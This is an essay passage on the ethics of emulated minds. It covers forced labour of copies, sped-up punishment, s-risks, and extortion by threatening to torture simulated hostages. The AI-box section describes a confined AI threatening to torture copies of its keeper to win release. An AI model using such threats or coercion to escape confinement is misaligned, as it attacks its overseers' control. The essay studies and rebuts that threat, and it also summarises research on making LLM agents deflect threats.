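Hanson's ems usually also have a right to suicide, but this gives them little protection from a host who keeps a backup, because he can restart a worker from the morning before she despaired. He can also start every copy of a lawyer from the minute after she agreed to the work, so that each one wakes up willing, works a shift and ends before she has time to regret it. Her willingness is genuine, but it shows only how she feels about the first day. A host could find out whether it lasts by letting some copies work for a month and then asking them.

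If Caplan is right about terror, abolishing slavery and giving ems real freedom to leave would not be enough to end torture. Another Overcoming Bias reader noted that if the threat of torture makes ems work harder, those who volunteer for it will outcompete and outnumber those who refuse.

### Competition from AI

All of this assumes that somebody needs emulated people to do the work. Before his book came out, Hanson told io9 that, at the rate of progress his colleagues reported, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI. AI has since advanced far faster. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. Such AI may now arrive before uploads do, so the upload era may never begin.

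In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin questions the economics of a short story in which hosts force copies of scanned people to operate vehicles, write reports and translate. The story implies that uploads are cheaper or more capable than the AI of its time. In reality, machine learning arrived before the technology for measuring brains, and AI already does all three jobs. If AI can do a lawyer's work for $1 a year, the owner of an uploaded lawyer who costs $10 a year to run can't charge much more than $1 for that work, however hard he drives her.

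In 2016, Mark Bahner, a commenter on Caplan's post, predicted that computers would drive cars and robots would build houses without anyone copying a talented driver or builder. He thought this would happen partly because people would demand legal rights for ems but not for machines without emotions. This assumes that the AI systems doing the work have no feelings.

Cheap AI would leave fewer people with a financial reason to enslave ems, but it would also make the remaining slavery easier to run. An AI guard can watch an em at the em's own speed, which answers McCluskey's point about owners who check in once a day. Some owners would still want ems because they need something that only one person knows, or because they want a human being for the sake of having one. Hanson told io9 that rich people might come to keep human servants as status symbols. He meant biological humans, but an uploaded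 one would be much easier to keep from leaving.

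## Suffering at high speed and in many copies

An owner who wants work from an uploaded mind has no reason to hurt her more than the work requires, but someone who orders punishment wants the prisoner's life to get worse. In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked whether technology could make prison sentences harsher without making them inhumane. A British court had just given life sentences, with a minimum of 30 years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved, beaten and murdered. Roache thought this almost laughably inadequate. One of her suggestions was to upload such criminals and run them a million times faster than a biological brain. A 1,000-year sentence would then take about eight and three-quarter hours of outside time (she gives eight and a half). Centuries of rehabilitation would take a few more hours, and this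 would cost taxpayers far less than keeping a prisoner alive in a cell for a millennium.

Roache had doubts about her own idea. The state would have to be sure that uploading moves the criminal into the computer, rather than killing him and punishing a copy, and she doubted that philosophers would ever settle this well enough. A commenter, David Wallace, objected that Britain already has no use for whips, racks and starvation diets because it thinks the state shouldn't inflict that much suffering on anyone, so it has no obvious need for a new way to inflict it. Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that 1,000 years of simulated hard labour would be a form of torture, because the psychological damage would be severe even without a body to injure.

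After newspapers made Roache sound like an advocate of torture, she wrote in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these methods. But she saw a problem for retributivists, who think a punishment should be proportional to the crime. Rules against inhumane treatment stop the state from treating child torturers as harshly as they treated their victims, so retributivists might look to technology for a harsher punishment that still passes as humane. She suspected that somebody might one day argue for this.

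### Experienced time and what it costs

The total time that a group of uploaded minds lives through is

experienced time = copies × speedup × outside time

If a host runs 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed for one hour, each copy lives through 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Together they live through a million hours, or about 114 years. If the police need a day to find the computer, the total is about 2,700 years. At 1/120 of human speed, the rate the Fudan simulation achieved, the same 1,000 copies would together live through just over eight hours in the first hour.

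By Hanson's estimate of hardware costs, running 1,000 fast copies that finish within an hour costs the host about as much as running one copy at normal speed for 114 years. But the fast copies need a million times as much hardware at once, which would be about a million of today's largest supercomputers by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model of spiking neurons. This may become cheaper. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and if emulations ever became that efficient, 114 years of experience would take about 20,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what two American homes use in a year.

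The cost of computing limits how much experience a host can produce, but not how bad that experience is, because an hour of agony should take about as much computing as an hour of reading. Cost also gives any one victim little protection, since someone whose single computer can't run a million people can still torment one person for as long as he pays for the electricity.

### How uploaded minds could create an s-risk

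A century of torture in an hour would be a terrible crime, but people who study s-risks are usually concerned with suffering on a much larger scale. Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large compared with the future suffering that people should expect and could do something about. The future as a whole need not be bad. In the paper's example, a future has 10^35 happy individuals, and some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one individual in ten billion is unhappy, but there are still more than a million billion times as many unhappy individuals as there are people alive today.

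On Earth alone, eight million uploaded minds running at 1,000 times human speed could together live through about as much time each year as everyone now alive. Reaching a total of 10^25 would presumably take the resources of many other planets.

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of things people want for other reasons, agential s-risks come from someone who causes suffering deliberately, and natural s-risks come from processes such as those that make wild animals suffer. Uploading is not a natural process, so the risks to uploaded minds mostly belong in the first two categories. The suffering would be incidental if companies everywhere edited and deleted millions of terrified copies to find loyal workers, and agential if a state ran its enemies in a simulated hell. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*,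 describes agential s-risks as intentional harm by beings with influence over many resources, which excludes a person with only one computer.

Four features make uploaded minds a likely way into both categories. One is copying, since a host who has one file needs only computing time to create a second victim. Another is privacy. Neighbours said they had heard Daniel Pelka screaming at night. Although none of them stopped it, they could have called the police. An instance on a private server makes no sound, and nobody outside may know she exists.

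An uploaded prisoner cannot escape by dying while the host keeps a backup. The host also controls everything that reaches her, so unlike a prisoner in an ordinary cell, she can look out of a window or tap on the wall to a neighbour only if the host allows it.

Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, lists conditions that make such outcomes more likely, including advanced technology, inadequate security and law enforcement, and people's values drifting further apart. Privacy makes law enforcement especially hard here, but letting inspectors search every computer for hidden victims would give the state access to every uploaded mind, including those it wanted to interrogate. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering alongside other disasters partly because measures against one can make another more likely.

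### Cruelty, punishment and indifference

Some people would hurt an uploaded mind because they enjoy it. The fact that torture is unprofitable won't deter them, since they are paying for pleasure. Althaus and Gloor mention sadists only as a possible small percentage of humanity. A sadist who wants to watch also gains little from running victims at high speed or in many copies. He lives at normal speed and can watch only one copy at a time, so he can follow about one of the million hours that the copies live through. He might be satisfied to know that the rest is happening, but sadism seems more likely to produce a few very long ordeals than a vast number of them.

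A state that punishes has a bigger budget and perhaps public support. It also has a direct use for speed, because courts measure the severity of punishment in years. Speaking to Live Science, Sandberg asked whether every copy of a person is guilty of what that person did before the copying. If courts decided that they were, a state could punish 1,000 people for one murder that they all remember committing.

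Sandberg, who was writing a paper on future punishments with Roache, doubted that extra suffering serves any purpose. In a comment on Davies's article, he called rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from others far more plausible reasons to punish, and neither requires extra suffering. The state could painlessly keep an uploaded criminal away from others by pausing him. Roache was still undecided about retribution. She thought it might help prevent vigilantism, and that it respects criminals in one way, by not using them as a means to another end.

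Althaus and Gloor give most space to suffering caused by indifference rather than cruelty. They worry especially about a powerful AI that doesn't care about suffering and would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. Their examples include worker robots and supercomputers that simulate past versions of Earth for research. They cite as precedents factory farming, in which technology has made animals' lives worse, and evolution, which produced a great deal of misery without aiming at it.

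A human host could do the same thing through carelessness. Suppose he goes home on Friday evening and leaves an instance running at 1,000 times human speed in an empty virtual room. When he comes back 60 hours later, she has been alone for almost seven years. Davies worried similarly about drugs that would speed up a prisoner's thoughts, because the prisoner would be alone with them.

Indifference seems to me the most likely cause of suffering on the largest scale, because ordinary businesses would pay for it. Someone could also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from people who care about it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's typology, warns against treating the example that comes to mind most easily as typical, and a sadist with a server is much easier to picture than suffering that nobody is watching.

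### Whether identical copies add suffering

The formula multiplies by the number of copies, which assumes that each copy adds suffering. This is easy to accept if the host treats the copies differently, but harder if he starts 1,000 instances from one saved state on identical computers and gives them the same inputs, so that they all have the same thoughts at the same moment. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks how many experiences there are in such a case. He calls the view that each brain has its own experience Duplication, and the view that identical brains share one experience Unification.

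Bostrom accepts Duplication, mainly because of the moral consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, chance alone will have produced every possible brain state somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain.

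Unification would also undermine science in such a universe. Some observers there will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. People can trust their own reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, right and wrong readings would be equally common.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side without ever jumping across the table, so Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are two streams of experience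 throughout, whichever brain is yours.

Companies often run important software on two machines at once in case one fails. On Bostrom's view, a host who does this with a suffering mind unintentionally doubles the suffering, because two complete servers running in lockstep produce two experiences. His test is whether each half of a system could run differently from the other if its inputs changed. A computer built from paired components that merge their signals after every step fails this test, so it produces only one experience. In an earlier draft, Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable parts could produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one, so the number of copies in the formula may not be a whole number.

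In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) asks whether repeating an experience matters, even if identical copies have separate experiences. He imagines that Alice, who is 21 and dying, can have her brain scanned and live on as an emulation. Programmers could run her life N times, or they could scan N different people and run each once. All the lives are good, and none affects the outside world. Kent calls it "replication futility" if running Alice N times is worth no more than running her once, and "replication inferiority" if it is merely worth less than running N different people.

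Kent doesn't claim a full answer, but he finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices is less good than creating a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life and then offered to repeat it exactly, his gratitude for the repeats would be muted. He also reads the philosopher Derek Parfit as leaning towards futility, because Parfit thought splitting into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years of life left.

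These intuitions are about good lives, and they don't apply well to torture. A billion happy Alices may seem to waste room that other people could have used, but lack of variety is not why people object to torture. If replication futility applied to pain, a rescuer who switched off 999 of 1,000 identical instances in agony would achieve nothing, which is very hard to believe. A milder discount would count more of the harm. If each additional copy counted 1% less than the one before, 1,000 copies would count as about 100, and the 114 years would shrink to about 11.

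Exact copies would be rare in practice, but Kent argues that tiny differences can't matter much. If repeating a life adds nothing, then repeating it with one pixel a slightly different shade adds almost nothing. He leaves open how different two lives must be before both count in full. A host could use that uncertainty to discount the suffering of many uploads, because people in extreme pain experience little else, and 1,000 of them may have very similar experiences. Kent warns that arguments about how alike people's lives are could become thinly coded attempts to dehumanise some disfavoured group.

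### Whether fast experience counts in full

An uploaded mind running at 1,000 times normal speed has 1,000 hours of thoughts in one outside hour, so if it suffers throughout, most people would say it suffers for 1,000 hours. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom relied on this intuition in 2021 when they argued that digital minds could one day account for most of the world's well-being. In *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), Mogensen argues that nobody has explained why felt time should matter.

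Mogensen considers two accounts of felt time. One draws on reports from people in car crashes and earthquakes, who say that everything seemed to move in slow motion. On this account, time may feel slow when thoughts speed up relative to events. But Mogensen argues that faster thoughts alone don't make a pain worse if its intensity stays the same.

On the other account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames mean more felt time. If people are briefly unconscious between frames, extra frames could make a pain worse by filling more of each second with it. But if a frame lasts x milliseconds and the gap after it lasts y, filling all the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With frames of 50 milliseconds and gaps of 450, the limit is ten. For a speedup of 1,000 to count in full on this account, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their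 waking lives.

The strongest intuition against Mogensen's view comes from his own example. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her whole life. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but both contain the same experiences in the same order. Many people feel sure that neither life is better. Mogensen replies that the two lives are indistinguishable only if one compares them by felt time, which assumes the point in dispute.

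He adds his own case of a mind with almost no memory that feels one constant pain, first for one second and then for two. The mind can't tell the difference at any moment, but the longer pain is worse.

Still, it would be stranger to count only clock time, because a host could then make torture worse by using a slower computer. An hour of pain takes five days on a computer running at 1/120 of normal speed, so it would count as 120 times as bad, although the victim has the same thoughts and remembers the same hour. Mogensen thinks clock time is a more plausible measure than it first appears, but he also takes seriously the possibility that neither clock time nor felt time matters in itself, and that the badness of a pain depends on something deeper which simulations at different speeds might share. In that case, the fast copy's 1,000 hours would count in full after all. That view seems to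 me more likely to be right, though the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* still lists the choice between clock time and felt time as an open question.

The table applies these views to the example of 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed for one hour.

| How speed counts | If every copy counts | If identical copies count once |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 114 years | 6 weeks |
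| Up to a limit of ten times | 14 months | 10 hours |
| Not at all (clock time only) | 6 weeks | 1 hour |

### What rewinding undoes, and whether a mind would break

Rewinding a victim after an hour of pain prevents some harm, because she won't have nightmares about that hour or dread the next one. But she still suffered through it, so a host who rewinds her can't say that he did no harm. Mogensen notes that someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing that it lasted five, and the same seems true of someone who believes that it lasted no time at all.

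Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for agonising or even lethal experiments if a backup will replace the copy that suffers. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, he said, though views on acceptable risk have changed before. Consent makes this much better than torture by a captor, but the copy in the experiment still feels all of the pain.

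A host who rewinds an instance and puts her through exactly the same hour again makes identical copies one after another. Kent found no reason to value copies differently based on whether they run at the same time or in sequence, so anyone who thinks 1,000 identical victims are worse than one should think the same about 1,000 repetitions.

Whether a mind would break down matters most for Roache's 1,000-year sentence. Davies thought a sentence several times the length of a normal life would leave a prisoner with a life not worth living. Owen Schaefer, who commented on Roache's post, had pointed out that most prisoners serving life aren't constantly trying to kill themselves. Davies expected that to change with much longer sentences, but said he would revise his view if the evidence went the other way. Sandberg expected people to adapt better, writing that "hopelessness is a killer" but that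 people are good at finding hope in minor things.

Nobody has evidence about a human mind that has run for 1,000 years. A faithful copy of a brain might forget the crime centuries before the sentence ended, and it would then be hard to say what the state was still punishing. But a host who only wants suffering does not need to run one mind for that long. In the example, each copy lives for six weeks. He could also get the same million hours from a million one-hour sessions, much as the slave owner starts a rested copy every morning.

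That method would be less useful to a court, because a convict whom the prison rewinds to the morning of his sentencing would not remember serving any of his sentence.

### How rare such cases would be

Torture will probably be a small part of uploaded life, because it earns nothing and most people find it repulsive. If the cost of running an upload rises in proportion to the time it experiences, torturers also can't increase their share of uploaded experience by running uploads faster. Torturers who controlled one millionth of the world's emulation hardware could then produce at most about a millionth of all uploaded experience at any speed.

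Althaus and Gloor also expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering. But they think some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, set the ratio much too high at a million to one. They suspect people underestimate future suffering partly because it is unpleasant to think about.

If only one in a million uploaded minds were in torment, a population of a trillion would still include a million victims. Someone who cares mainly about the balance of good and bad may find this future acceptable, while someone who gives special weight to the worst lives may not.

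The Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that astronomical suffering may sound far-fetched but thinks its probability is not negligible. Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there were 20 independent routes to such an outcome, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. But for uploaded minds the routes aren't independent, because they all require that emulation works and that emulations can feel. If there is a 30% chance that both are true, and the 2% figures apply only in that case, the total falls to about 10%.

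Even a much smaller chance could matter at this scale. A one-in-1,000 chance that ten billion minds will each suffer for a year amounts to an expected ten million years of suffering. But nobody knows the probability or the number of victims, and anyone can offset a tenfold cut in the probability by imagining ten times as many victims. Such estimates are a good reason to take precautions that require little effort, but they are too unreliable to support any particular total.

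Precautions against indifference may be the easiest to take. Software could pause any fast instance after one outside minute without contact. At 1,000 times human speed, the woman in the empty room would then spend about 17 hours alone instead of almost seven years. A careless host would have little reason to object to this timer, but a host who wanted to hurt her would turn it off.

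## Threats to torture simulated people as a means of extortion

A host can also hurt an uploaded mind to get something from somebody else. In a short story from April 2026, an Israeli company scans Oren, whose father, Eli, made his fortune in military software, and a stolen copy reaches the Chinese government. Officials phone Eli, let him hear Oren's voice, and demand the key to a back door he has hidden in the software. Eli refuses at first because hundreds of thousands of people could die if he hands over the key, and he thinks a few hours of his son's suffering can't outweigh that. The officials then show him a simulated world that they have spent weeks tuning to make Oren as miserable as possible, and tell him that Oren will spend trillions of hours there. Eli starts typing the key and slows down only when Oren begins to twitch oddly on the screen. A self-destruct mechanism that the company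 built into the copy has started to wipe it.

This is fiction, and nobody has ever held an uploaded hostage. But the officials face the same calculation as any other extortionist.

### When a threat pays

Let D be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, c what it costs him to carry out the threat, and q the chance that the target gives in. Suppose he has committed himself to carrying out every threat that a target refuses. He then gains on average when

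qD > (1 − q)c

which is the same as q > c/(D + c). The table sets D at 10.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Targets must give in more often than | Threats carried out per payment at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 | 9% | 10 |
| 5 | 33% | 2 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.5 |

Simulated hostages are worst off when threats are cheap to carry out. An extortionist who can torture a copy for the price of some electricity can profit even if only about one target in 100 pays, and he will then torture about 100 copies for each payment. If carrying out a threat costs him twice what he demands, he needs two-thirds of his targets to pay just to break even.

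Besides paying for electricity, a criminal extortionist risks prison, and a government risks retaliation and the loss of future trade. How much risk they will accept also depends on the demand, since a key that unlocks a country's intelligence system is worth a great deal of risk.

If the threatener cares only about this one demand, he gains nothing by torturing Oren once Eli has refused. Eli might guess this, which weakens the threat. Kidnappers sometimes injure a hostage to prove that they are serious, but if they kill the hostage, they have nothing left to bargain with. Someone holding a copy can torture it to death in front of the father, restore it from the saved state and repeat his demand.

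A bigger threat isn't always more convincing. If emulations ever ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, a trillion hours of torture would use 20 billion kilowatt-hours and cost $2 billion at ten cents each. Eli would have good reason to doubt that anyone would spend so much after he had refused. Ten years of torture would cost about $175, so he should find that threat much easier to believe.

### Paying for a copy that the threatener keeps

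Unlike a kidnapper who releases his hostage, someone who sends back a copy of Oren can keep another, and no one can prove that he hasn't. In the story, the officials give Eli the source code of their machine to show that it will stop once they have the key. But Eli could learn from the code only what that machine does, not whether another copy of Oren was on a disk in another building. The officials, however, can check Eli's side of the bargain by trying the key.

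Companies that pay hackers to delete stolen data have the same problem. PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for many American schools, paid after a breach in December 2024. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes how a student, Matthew Lane, used a stolen login to move the records to a server in Ukraine. PowerSchool then received a threat to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless it paid about $2.85 million in Bitcoin.

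PowerSchool told its customers that it had observed the deletion of the stolen data, according to the blogger Dissent (2025) in *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*. A Wisconsin school district's letter to parents, quoted by WPR, passed on the assurance that "no additional copies exist". Five months later, school districts were receiving extortion demands, according to *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025). PowerSchool then told Cybersecurity Dive that there had always been a risk the hackers would keep the data, despite the "assurances and evidence" they had provided.

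An earlier victim, a telecommunications company, had asked Lane whether paying would end the threat. He replied, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now."

Like PowerSchool, other victims have paid extortionists who then kept their data. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency took over the computers of LockBit, then the most harmful ransomware group in the world. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* reports that some of the data on them belonged to victims who had paid. Its *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published that May, concludes that the group did not routinely delete stolen data after payment. Of the 119 LockBit affiliates who had negotiated with victims, 39 appeared never to have received any money. Publishing stolen files takes little money or effort, so a gang can keep making threats even if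 many victims refuse to pay.

A copy can also pass to someone who never made any promise. In 2026, after hackers calling themselves Icarus stole data from the research firm Klue, a second hacker began extorting the firm's customers. Cyber Daily reported that Icarus asked Klue to tell the customers not to pay this "other party". The second hacker alleged that Klue had already paid someone from Icarus, but nobody has confirmed this.

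Let P be what paying costs the target and H the harm the threatener threatens. Let p be the chance that he does the harm if the target refuses, and r the chance that he does it even after payment. Paying is worth it only if

(p − r)H > P

According to figures from the insurer Resilience, reported by CyberMaterial, clients who paid to keep stolen data private still had a 30% to 40% chance of harm. Those who refused fared only slightly worse. If the chance of harm is 35% after paying and 45% after refusing, payment reduces it by only ten percentage points. A company might well refuse to pay for that reduction, but a father might give everything he owned for the same reduction in the chance that his son would be tortured for centuries.

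These figures may overstate the risk of torture after payment. A gang that has been paid can still make money by selling the data, but it gains nothing by torturing a copy unless it enjoys doing so. It does, however, have good reason to keep the copy and demand more. In a survey of 953 companies reported by Paubox (2026), more than a third of those that paid a ransom later received a second demand. Eli can hand over the key only once, but the officials could return the next year and demand something else.

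### What makes a target easy to extort

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann gives three rough conditions for extortion to be feasible. The threatener must have much more to gain than to lose. The target must save much less by refusing successfully than she would lose if the threatener followed through. And carrying out the threat must hurt the target far more than it hurts the threatener. Uploaded hostages fit the third condition especially well, because an hour of computing costs little and can put an upload through an hour of agony.

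In Baumann's example, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formula above, she profits on average if Bob gives in more than a third of the time. If Bob has a button of his own that would cost Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500. She would then need him to give in more than 71% of the time. In the story, Eli could also retaliate, by using his back door to cripple the Chinese military's own version of his software, but he mentions this only after he has lost Oren, too late to deter anyone.

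Baumann discusses several other factors, and most of them matter for uploaded hostages too:

| Factor | Effect on extortion | With an uploaded hostage |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Giving in attracts more threats | Anyone else with a copy learns that the family pays |
| Commitment | The target must believe that the threatener will follow through | He can torture one instance as a demonstration and still have the hostage |
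| Other people | Coordinated retaliation deters threats | A thief abroad may be hard to identify |
| Preparation | Targets can build alliances or hold wealth that is useless to a threatener | A family can give the key to somebody who doesn't love the hostage |
| Checking compliance | Threats are less attractive if the target can fake giving in | A key is easy to test, but a promise to change a policy is not |

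Each side also tries to predict the other, and Baumann finds no obvious solution even when both predict perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and never make the threat, or he might commit himself first, and the target might foresee that and give in.

A threatener who has copies of both Eli and Oren could make the call to Eli's copy first, rewinding it and changing the wording until the copy gave in. But if the copy refused every time, the threatener would have good evidence that the real Eli would refuse too. Being easy to predict therefore protects people who would really refuse, but it also lets a threatener find out who is bluffing.

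Baumann thinks governments should never pay ransoms. If terrorists capture an American journalist and demand $1 million, he argues, paying would strengthen them and encourage others to take hostages. The G8 countries promised not to pay such ransoms, but he says only the United States and Britain have kept the promise. Families find such a promise even harder to keep, because they have less reputation to protect and love the hostage more.

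### Simulated strangers

Sceptics doubt that many people would give in to threats like these. If somebody told the US president that 10^50 simulated people would suffer unless he changed a policy, he would probably think that person was mad. One identifiable American hostage would worry him far more. Anyone willing to torture simulated strangers could also threaten the target's career, body or family, and those threats don't depend on what the target believes about digital minds.

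Extortionists already threaten to harm people their targets care about. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a group called SLSH that steals company data and quickly moves on to threatening executives and their families with violence. Vegans provide a rough present-day test of the sceptics' view. Many care deeply about animals, and torturing animals is cheap, yet criminals rarely use this threat to extort them. Vegans are scattered and have little to offer as a group, and giving in once would invite endless demands.

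The sceptics seem right about simulated strangers, as long as torture is expensive enough to matter. If only one target in 1,000 gives in to a $10,000 demand, a threatener who carries out every refused threat makes money only if carrying out each one costs him less than about $10. He would probably bluff, since nobody can see whether he tortures anyone, but he might torture some of the simulated people on camera to prove that his threats are real.

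### When the hostage is a child

A parent is much more likely to give in. Oren is one person, and Eli knows his voice. SLSH has threatened executives' families, which suggests that extortionists expect relatives to be good leverage, but we can't tell from this how often such threats work.

Eli would also have to decide whether the copy is his son. If the biological Oren were safe at home, Eli could phone him and perhaps feel less pressure to give in. But the copy would remember the same childhood and beg in the same voice. If it could feel, its pain would be no less real because another Oren was safe. The voice might come from a program that only imitates Oren and feels nothing, and Eli couldn't tell the difference over the phone. That uncertainty gives him a reason to refuse, but few parents would take much comfort in it.

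Ordinary threats are not clearly better for the extortionist either. To kidnap a living child, he has to get near the child, hide the child and collect the money without being caught. If he already has a stolen scan, he can do everything from another country. Kidnapping doesn't require a supercomputer, but that advantage shrinks if emulation becomes cheaper.

### When the hostage might be you

In 2010 the philosopher Stuart Armstrong described a threat that an AI could use to escape confinement. The AI is shut in a box and can communicate only by text. It tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him inside the box and torture each for 1,000 years of experienced time. Dave may not care about copies, so the AI adds that it will start them all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. It then asks how sure he is that he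 is outside the box, implying that he may be one of the copies.

The blog Slate Star Codex retells the case under the name "simulation capture", with a million copies and one real person. If they all have the same experiences, and Dave should think himself equally likely to be any of them, his chance of being the original is 1 in 1,000,001. If he believes the threat and refuses, he should expect to be tortured himself, so the threat against other people becomes a threat against him.

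Dave has several good replies. An AI that knows him only from typed conversation couldn't make an exact copy of him. It would also gain nothing by torturing the copies after he had refused, unless it had bound itself to do so. Nobody should let out an AI that is prepared to torture millions of people. And if Dave always switches off any AI that threatens him, an AI able to simulate him should foresee this and not make the threat.

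The most important reply is that only the original Dave can open the box, and the AI can't torture him while the box stays shut. So if Dave cares mainly about what happens to the world, he should act as though he is the original and refuse. But if he cares mainly about what he will experience next, the threat still gives him some reason to comply, because if he refuses, the copies will refuse too and suffer for it.

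Uploading would make the first reply much weaker. An AI or a human captor with a stolen scan of Dave could copy him. An uploaded Dave could not rule out being one of the copies by looking around, because whoever runs a copy controls everything it sees.

Someone who expects to be scanned could decide beforehand never to give in to threats against her copies, and tell everyone. Her copies would remember making that decision, so a captor who questioned them would learn that it was sincere. This might deter him, but if he threatened her anyway, the copies would suffer because she refused to give in, and they might well have changed their minds about the decision by then.

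### Giving the threatener a harmless target

Refusing to give in lowers q, but it doesn't help a hostage when the threatener follows through. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposes making that outcome harmless by having the target adopt an extra, meaningless goal, so that threateners aim at that instead of what the target really cares about. In his example, Alice starts to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob then threatens to make the sphere unless she pays, instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he follows through, he makes the sphere and nobody is hurt.

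To work, the proposal has to meet several requirements:

1. The new goal must not interfere with ordinary life. Platinum spheres of that size are rare, and Alice could also arrange to care about them only when somebody makes one as a threat.
2. It must be separate from her real goals. "Prevent murder" would be a bad choice, because a death threat would hit both goals at once.
3. It should have no upper limit. If Alice dislikes larger spheres more, Bob can raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.
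4. Bob must believe that she has really changed. She should announce the change before making it, because afterwards she will want to hide her new weakness.
5. Threatening her must be about as attractive as before. If the change makes threats less profitable, extortionists may punish her for it, and if it makes them more profitable, she will receive more of them.

The fifth requirement is very hard to meet for an uploaded hostage. A platinum sphere of that size would weigh almost 900 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars. A thief who can torture a copy for the price of electricity would not make spheres instead. The substitute would have to be something that costs him about as much as the torture, such as burning the same amount of money.

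Baumann admits that Alice may still lose whatever Bob demands, since she ideally responds to the new threats as she did to the old ones. He also admits that people can't easily change what they care about. An uploaded person might be able to, if somebody could edit her precisely enough. But if she then dreaded the sphere as much as her child's torture, Bob could make her suffer terribly just by making one, so the idea fits an AI agent without feelings much better.

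Surrogate goals may also fail to deflect threats within families. If Alice's relatives want her to live but each choose a different surrogate goal, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob might prefer the death threat. Baumann suggests that people with similar real goals should choose similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how they would coordinate this.

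The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the change wouldn't last. Once Alice truly hates platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect herself from threats to create them as she once had for death threats, so she might adopt a third goal or delete the second. Baumann replies that she could also come to value keeping her new goals. Yudkowsky later suggested that she choose to hate something that already happens sometimes and takes few resources to prevent, so that she would have a reason to keep caring about it even if nobody threatened her.

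### Testing the idea on language models

Eli could avoid changing his own mind by giving the key to an AI agent and telling it to treat a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to spend the same amount torturing Oren. The officials could then burn money instead of torturing him. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models behave this way. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the first version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses, and in the second it threatens to burn its own money.

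Simply instructing the models to treat the two threats alike worked badly. Training a model on examples worked best, and a three-step method worked almost as well. In that method, the first prompt has the model check for a threat to burn money, the second has it rewrite that threat as the ordinary one, and the third has it respond in a fresh conversation, where nothing shows that the original threat was harmless.

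Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, and training changed it by about 9%. Beforehand, some models had given in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to give in to pointless ones.

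The researchers tested old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models would probably follow the instructions better. A larger limitation is that the threats came from prepared scenarios, not a live opponent. The researchers showed that an agent can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but not that an extortionist would believe this and choose the harmless kind.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

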